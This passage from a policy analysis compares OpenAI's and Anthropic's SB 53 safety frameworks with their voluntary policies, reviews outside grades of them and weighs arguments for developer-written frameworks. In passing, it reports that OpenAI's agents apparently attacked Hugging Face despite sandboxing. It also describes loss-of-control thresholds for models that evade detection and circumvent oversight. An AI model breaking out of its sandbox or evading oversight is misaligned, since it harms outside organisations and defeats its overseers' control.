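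The same reasoning applies to the pledge to pause training, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. It had already named the compliance framework as its legal document, so SB 53 probably did not require it to justify the change. Two months before dropping the pledge, Anthropic had written that the law ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic announced the change openly, but the law's framework duty probably did not require it to.

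The split also makes a complaint like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex less likely to succeed. In February, the Midas Project could point to a rule in the Preparedness Framework about safeguards for models with high cyber capability. The Frontier Governance Framework has no comparable rule, so a critic making the same complaint today would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is still legally binding.

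OpenAI's Preparedness Framework arguably counts as a frontier AI framework under SB 53, because the law defines one by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and the framework it published to satisfy SB 53 "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes deployment decisions. A court might treat that appendix as part of the legal framework. It would be less likely to include the whole document, because OpenAI expressly reserved it for practices that go beyond the law.

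The ban on false statements applies to both documents. Anthropic could be liable for falsely telling the public that outsiders had reviewed a risk report, even though the promise of a review was voluntary.

Separating the documents may let a company experiment in a voluntary policy without risking a $1 million penalty for each commitment that turns out to be impractical. But the public then has to read both to learn what the company intends to do and what the law requires.

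### OpenAI's legal and voluntary frameworks

The Frontier Governance Framework covers California's ten topics, but its structure is more European. It moves from identifying risks to analyzing them and then deciding whether to accept them. METR (2025) used the same sequence in a sample framework based mainly on the EU Code. OpenAI also uses the European term "systemic risk" for catastrophic risk under SB 53.

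| Topic in SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework | Compared with the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Draws on ISO 42001 and the federal NIST risk management framework | Goes further |
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyber, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation | Covers more risks, with similar thresholds for biology |
| Mitigations | "Appropriate" safeguards, not assigned to particular tiers | Falls short |
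| Review before deployment | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Firmer wording |
| Third parties | OpenAI "may" consult them | No firmer |
| Updates | Assessment every 12 months; published log of material changes with reasons | Adds a deadline of 30 days |
| Security of weights | Lists controls such as encryption and approval by several people | Not tied to a model's capability |
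| Incidents | A response plan, with reports to authorities by the legal deadlines | Mostly new |
| Governance | Names the legal entity responsible for SB 53 | Refers to the older framework for details |
| Internal use | Some models and some risks | Still partial |

The two companies' documents differ from their voluntary policies most clearly on thresholds, internal use and outside evaluators.

#### Thresholds

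OpenAI published its thresholds in the framework it wrote to satisfy SB 53, although the law arguably requires only a description of how a developer sets them. That framework's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons are essentially the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal framework, omits most of what should happen when a model reaches a higher tier. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards at the High threshold and a halt in development at the Critical one. The Frontier Governance Framework promises only safeguards tailored to the model's capability, so a model could move from the second tier to the third without triggering any named action.

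OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. SB 53 does not require such a promise, and this one is hard to enforce because OpenAI decides what is acceptable and relies on a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. This is a sensible precaution, but the sentence describes past practice and does not commit the company to doing the same with its next model.

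The legal framework covers more subjects than the voluntary one. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, though its upper tiers cover only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that much of nuclear weapons work is classified and that building a weapon also requires material and equipment that are hard to obtain. The framework also has tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it has not yet written any for manipulation.

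Anthropic also sorts capabilities into tiers in its compliance framework. This framework and Anthropic's voluntary policy each cover areas that the other omits. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the compliance framework's subjects as cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its December description did not include harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber offense.

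SB 53 may therefore give California more power over Anthropic's cyber commitments than over its commitments on automated research. The addition of manipulation probably reflects the EU Code, which covers it, more than SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out.

#### Internal use

OpenAI applies its legal framework to models it has released, "and in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 is broader and covers any catastrophic risk from internal use. For example, an employee could create such a risk by using an unreleased model to design a pathogen, even if the model did exactly what it was told.

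OpenAI could reply that the act only requires it to describe its approach, and that its approach is to concentrate on models that escape oversight. This reply is weak because a developer could use the same reasoning to leave out almost any part of a required topic.

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen this part of the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass other organizations' security. If OpenAI had added the same promise to its own Frontier Governance Framework, SB 53 would have required it to comply without an amendment, but that would not have bound its competitors.

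The framework already contains one sentence that is relevant to the attack: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and egress means outgoing network connections. OpenAI may have broken a binding promise if it ran the agents without these restrictions, but it probably kept that promise if the restrictions were in place, even though they failed to stop the agents. The words "by default" also leave room for exceptions during testing.

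Anthropic's voluntary policy requires risk reports every three to six months. According to Anthropic, these explain whether it will continue developing and deploying its models in light of the risks. The reports are public, unlike the quarterly summaries about internal use that SB 53 requires companies to send to the state.

#### Outside evaluators

In the three sentences on outside experts in its legal framework, OpenAI says that it may seek their input, that this may include independent evaluators, and that it may rely on published or commissioned research. Because all of this is optional, OpenAI could release every future model without outside testing and still comply.

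In practice, OpenAI does much more. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to keep using them. If it stopped to save time, it would have to reflect the change in its transparency reports, but it would not have broken its framework.

Anthropic has a firmer process for outside review, but it is in the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the framework Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53. Both companies therefore have more outside scrutiny than SB 53 clearly requires them to keep.

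### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

The most detailed assessment is by Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They gave supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement with each of the 780 scores. They grouped the criteria into four areas, from identifying risks to governing the company's decisions about them.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company reached on each criterion would score 54%.

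| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because the researchers took their criteria from industries that have managed risk for decades. The 54% figure is more damaging to the companies, because each practice behind it was already in use at a competitor. The largest gap was in governance, where companies could make changes such as appointing a risk officer or bringing in an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough.

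Most companies also scored near zero for looking for risks they had not already identified. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. OpenAI's later legal framework has the same weakness, using the word "appropriate" more than a dozen times in 20 pages.

The study appeared in December 2025, so it could not have covered the framework OpenAI published to satisfy SB 53, and it is best read as a baseline from before the law took effect. It measured whether companies had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or they kept it.

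The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough comparison of frameworks before and after the law took effect. For the 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven researchers and governance experts graded each company on evidence up to 3 June. They used four indicators for frameworks, which match the four areas above. The table compares their grades with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

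| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Two grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. On the institute's numerical scale, where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0, the five companies' average rose from 1.90 to 1.94. SB 53 may have led companies to publish more, but it did not noticeably improve reviewers' opinion of what they published.

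These grades are imprecise because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the grades cover more than a company's legal document. Alibaba Cloud's framework grade rose from F to D- even though it had not published a framework, because reviewers gave it some credit for Chinese regulation. Also, xAI published its latest edition after the June evidence deadline.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that the updated frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. It also criticized leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. This gap is close to a legal problem because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer applies safeguards and reviews them when deciding to deploy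 a model.

SB 53 sets no minimum quality for these frameworks, so a company could receive a grade of 8% and still comply. A company with excellent tests could also violate the act if its framework doesn't say how it responds to incidents. There appears to be no published assessment of whether the frameworks comply.

### How much detail to require

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail among the early choices that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". They see SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy.

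This purpose suggests that, at a minimum, outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has done what its framework describes. OpenAI's promise to publish material changes within 30 days meets this standard, but its promise of appropriate safeguards does not, because nobody could say in advance what would break it. The Carnegie report also warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, which is a reason for the state to be careful about dictating the tests themselves.

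The report's ideas may well reach the people making these choices. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

Stelling and colleagues describe a format that would provide this detail without the state choosing the content. A company would pair a measure of risk with a measure of how well its safeguards work. For example, it might write that if a model breaks into three of ten well-defended test networks, the company's filters must stop 99% of the attack requests that testers try before release. The company would choose both numbers and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Outsiders could then criticize the numbers, and an auditor could check whether the company had met them.

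A company using a format like this could still choose weak numbers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), therefore wants the federal government to define what makes a framework adequate and to check independently that companies meet that standard. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's recommendations of 18 November similarly call for the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

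Either proposal would need new legislation. California could issue guidance on the level of detail expected much sooner, and that guidance would be most useful before companies next revise their documents. OpenAI has promised to assess its framework at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, so its first assessment is due by 1 January 2027.

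## Arguments for and against writing developers' practice into law

Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act have defended the framework duty on several grounds. Together, their case has four premises:

1. Leading developers already write and follow safety frameworks, so the duty is workable.
2. Developers know most about the risks of their models, so they should decide what goes into a framework.
3. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for later rules.
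4. A light duty was the most that could become law.

Supporters differ on which of these matters most. Anthropic appealed to existing practice when it endorsed SB 53, while Singer, Ziosi and colleagues emphasize developers' expertise and the need for evidence. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

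The critics also disagree with one another. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. The trade associations that opposed the bill thought it would burden companies too heavily, and some critics object to a single state making these rules at all.

### Leading developers already do this

The act's first year supports the claim that the duty is workable. Anthropic and xAI had frameworks ready before the act took effect, and OpenAI later wrote one document for both California and the European Union. The disputes since then have been about what companies promised and whether they did it, not about whether a large developer can write a framework.

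A rule that the leading companies already meet changes little at those companies, which train many of the most capable models. The law might therefore have the least effect on the companies whose models pose the greatest danger.

Supporters can reply that the rule binds companies that lag behind. CSIS cites a 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping terrorists with biological or cyber attacks. It also cites the Midas Project's tracker of the promises companies made in Seoul, in which Anthropic received a B- and other leading laboratories a C or worse. The claim that leading developers already follow these practices was therefore true of only a few companies, and it described their documents better than their conduct.

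SB 53 puts some pressure on the other developers, because a company that barely tests will have little to put in its transparency reports. It isn't yet clear that this pressure has worked. Since the act took effect, the Future of Life Institute has raised its grade for Meta's framework but lowered its grade for xAI's.

Supporters also argue that the law stops companies from cutting back their safety programs. Anthropic warned in 2025 that without a law, developers might do so to keep up with rivals.

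Suppose two developers each spend three weeks testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. One cuts the test to three days and releases its model first. SB 53 requires that developer to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The other developer starts losing customers, so it makes the same cut and publishes a similar justification. Both have complied with the act, even though they now test for three days instead of three weeks.

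A three-week minimum for all companies would have prevented this, but SB 53 lets each company set its own minimum and lower it later. Anthropic's argument about competition therefore supports a stronger law than the one the company endorsed. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that a company can discard a commitment just by publishing a new policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause training, which SB 53 did not prevent.

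Publicity may still deter some companies, since an executive who has to explain a cut in writing may decide against it. Outsiders cannot count the cuts that executives considered and rejected, so this benefit could exist without appearing in the evidence.

### Developers know most about the risks

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting frontier AI companies, which hold much of the relevant expertise, to design suitable ways to manage risk. A company knows how it trained a model, which safeguards failed in testing and roughly what its next model will be able to do. A state official writing detailed rules would have to ask the company for most of this information.

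The weak step in the argument is the move from knowing about a risk to deciding how much of it other people should bear. Suppose a company's engineers find that attackers get past a filter once in every 200 attempts. The company is best placed to measure that rate. But whether the rate is low enough to release the model is a question about public safety, on which engineers have no special authority, and the company's owners make money if the answer is yes.

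Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 sets no standard for whether a company's commitments are good enough. It argues that a company could say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. This slightly overstates the problem, because a document with no protocols would not count as a framework under the act, though one with very thin protocols might.

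The group's other, more troubling example is a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already on the market. SB 53 does not oblige the company to reduce that risk unless its own framework requires it to.

CSIS makes the same point with Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly because it could find software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organizations. CSIS considers the decision consistent with what companies had promised in Seoul, but notes that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons.

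Bailey's point about the speed of AI is the best reply. For example, a state might require every developer to test its models on a fixed set of 100 virology questions. If every new model could answer all of them a year later, the test would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, but companies would still have to run it. A developer writing its own framework could replace the test immediately.

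This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is less persuasive against a general standard such as SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which would have become more demanding as the industry's methods improved. But a company can't be sure in advance what a general standard requires, and Anthropic and Governor Hochul both objected to this kind of uncertainty.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a middle option for federal law. Agencies would set standards through a formal process, drawing on the best practices in companies' own commitments, and then hold every company to minimum safety measures. Developers would still supply most of the knowledge, but agencies would decide what was sufficient. Agencies could update the standards without a new statute, though the group concedes that setting standards is slow.

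Events in 2026 also suggest that developers know less than the premise assumes. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and it could not definitively measure how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently. Both cases suggest that a company's expertise in building a model does not guarantee that it knows what the model will do, though neither shows that a state agency would have known more. This makes outside testing more important.

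### Disclosure produces evidence for later rules

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the choice between regulating too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". They see SB 53 as a way to resolve it, by making companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices while legislators decide what to do next. Brookings similarly says disclosure creates the "information infrastructure" for future AI policy.

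Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, which recommended this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But he and his colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California will also have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

They also write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That overstates what SB 53 does, since it requires no audit and gives officials no right to inspect a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that the state may end up enforcing the act only in fairly egregious cases. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom contributor agrees that the state laws are progress but argues that the public still depends almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it. Fathom has an interest in this argument because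 it helped develop the system of independent verification organizations that the article promotes.

The states also have few people to check compliance. New York's oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026. California's Department of Justice had expected an earlier version of SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft federal Great American AI Act of June 2026 would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. That is 50 times California's estimate, but it would pay for all of CAISI's work. CAISI also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, though CSIS reports that this federal testing is voluntary.

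Supporters can reply that the state doesn't have to do all the checking, because researchers, journalists and competitors can read what companies publish. This has worked at least once, when the Midas Project challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But the reports on models used inside the company are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

Disclosure under SB 53 may also produce better evidence of how companies behave than of how large the risks are, because the law lets each company choose its own tests. Suppose two companies each report that their model gives amateurs no meaningful help with biological weapons. One tested 200 people in a laboratory over several weeks, and the other asked five employees to try the model for an afternoon. If the published summaries leave out these details, a legislator would learn that both companies were confident, but not which model was more dangerous.

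The act's narrow definition of an incident limits the evidence further. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that the high bar for reporting would reduce the burden on companies but might make it harder for governments to address future harms. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face to California. The public learned what happened from Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, which all published accounts without relying on SB 53.

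It is too early to say whether the act has given lawmakers useful evidence. When Newsom published his recommendations for further laws, the state had not issued its first annual report on incidents. His advisers may have learned something from the companies' published frameworks, but the known incidents of 2026 probably influenced them more.

### A light duty was the most that could pass

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Supporters can argue that this approach is realistic because stricter bills have fared poorly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

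| Text | Strongest duties | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable care; no release that poses an unreasonable risk; outside audits | The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Appropriate safeguards; no deployment that poses an unreasonable risk | The legislature passed it, and Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers replace most of it |
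| SB 53, July 2025 | A protocol in "specific detail"; outside audits from 2030 | Wiener removed both requirements in September 2025 |
| SB 53, final | A framework that the developer writes and must follow | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A similar framework, with outside audits from 2028 | Governor Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |

Both of the stricter bills passed their legislatures. The obstacle in each state was the governor, so the premise is a claim about what Newsom and Hochul would sign.

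The evidence on Newsom's position is mixed. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), attributes his veto of SB 1047 to concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk. CCIA was one of the groups that opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. But Newsom's veto message focused on which models SB 1047 covered, so he might have accepted somewhat stronger duties. His staff helped negotiate the text of SB 53, yet Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

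Wiener seems to agree that the governor was the obstacle. In February 2026, he said audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for just over a month.

SB 53's existence probably influenced Hochul more than any fixed limit on what she would accept. CSIS suggests that California's final text created a "lock-in effect", after which New York's law and a Massachusetts bill moved quickly toward the same benchmark. California may have made a heavier duty less likely in New York by passing a light one.

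The best evidence against the premise is Illinois, which enacted an audit requirement less than a year after Wiener dropped his in California. Illinois lawmakers had SB 53 to build on and another ten months of AI development to worry about, so their law doesn't prove that California could have required audits in 2025. It does suggest that a light first law can hold back one state while helping another go further.

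The political limits have loosened since then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The earlier limits may explain why lawmakers accepted SB 53 in 2025, but they are no longer a good reason to leave the duty as light as it is. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support a "minimum common denominator" and doubts that even a legal mandate for them would be enough in the long run.

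### Whether the rule should be a state's or the nation's

The trade associations' most durable argument is that AI rules should be national. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, told a panel in December 2026 that companies need a consistent national standard. He warned that conflicting state rules could be especially costly for small businesses, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* objected in 2025 that California's many AI bills would give it outsized influence over a national industry.

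The argument about small businesses has little force against the framework duty, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument about conflicting rules is also weaker here than for AI laws in general. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden opponents had predicted, because New York had copied so much from California. Illinois has since added its audit requirement, but developers can probably use one framework for all three states.

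R Street's objection is harder to answer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks California, New York and Illinois may well set a national standard in practice, because developers are likely to follow the strictest common rules everywhere. Voters in the other 47 states had no say in these rules, though Congress could replace them at any time and has not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed a similar bill, defends the state laws as experiments that Congress can learn from.

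If Congress acts, the safety framework requirement will probably survive in some form. The frontier provisions of the Great American AI Act closely follow the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees, partly because Congress changes laws slowly. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct an outdated definition fairly easily, but the same definition in a federal statute might last for years after people agreed it was wrong. The group therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to change which developers the law covers and what they must report. It also wants federal experts to have legal authority to respond to an imminent catastrophe, which SB 53 does not give to anyone. The distinction between state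 and federal law is sound, so someone can consistently support SB 53 in California and oppose the same text in Congress.

The FRONTIER Act, which now carries the draft's safety provisions, raises a further problem for the argument from evidence. As introduced, it would prevent states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could then do much less with what they learned from developers' disclosures. Fiefia also objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

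On 19 November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, instead proposed making the federal law a minimum and letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A court or agency might then have to decide whether a state law is more protective if it requires a more detailed framework but gives companies more time to report an incident.
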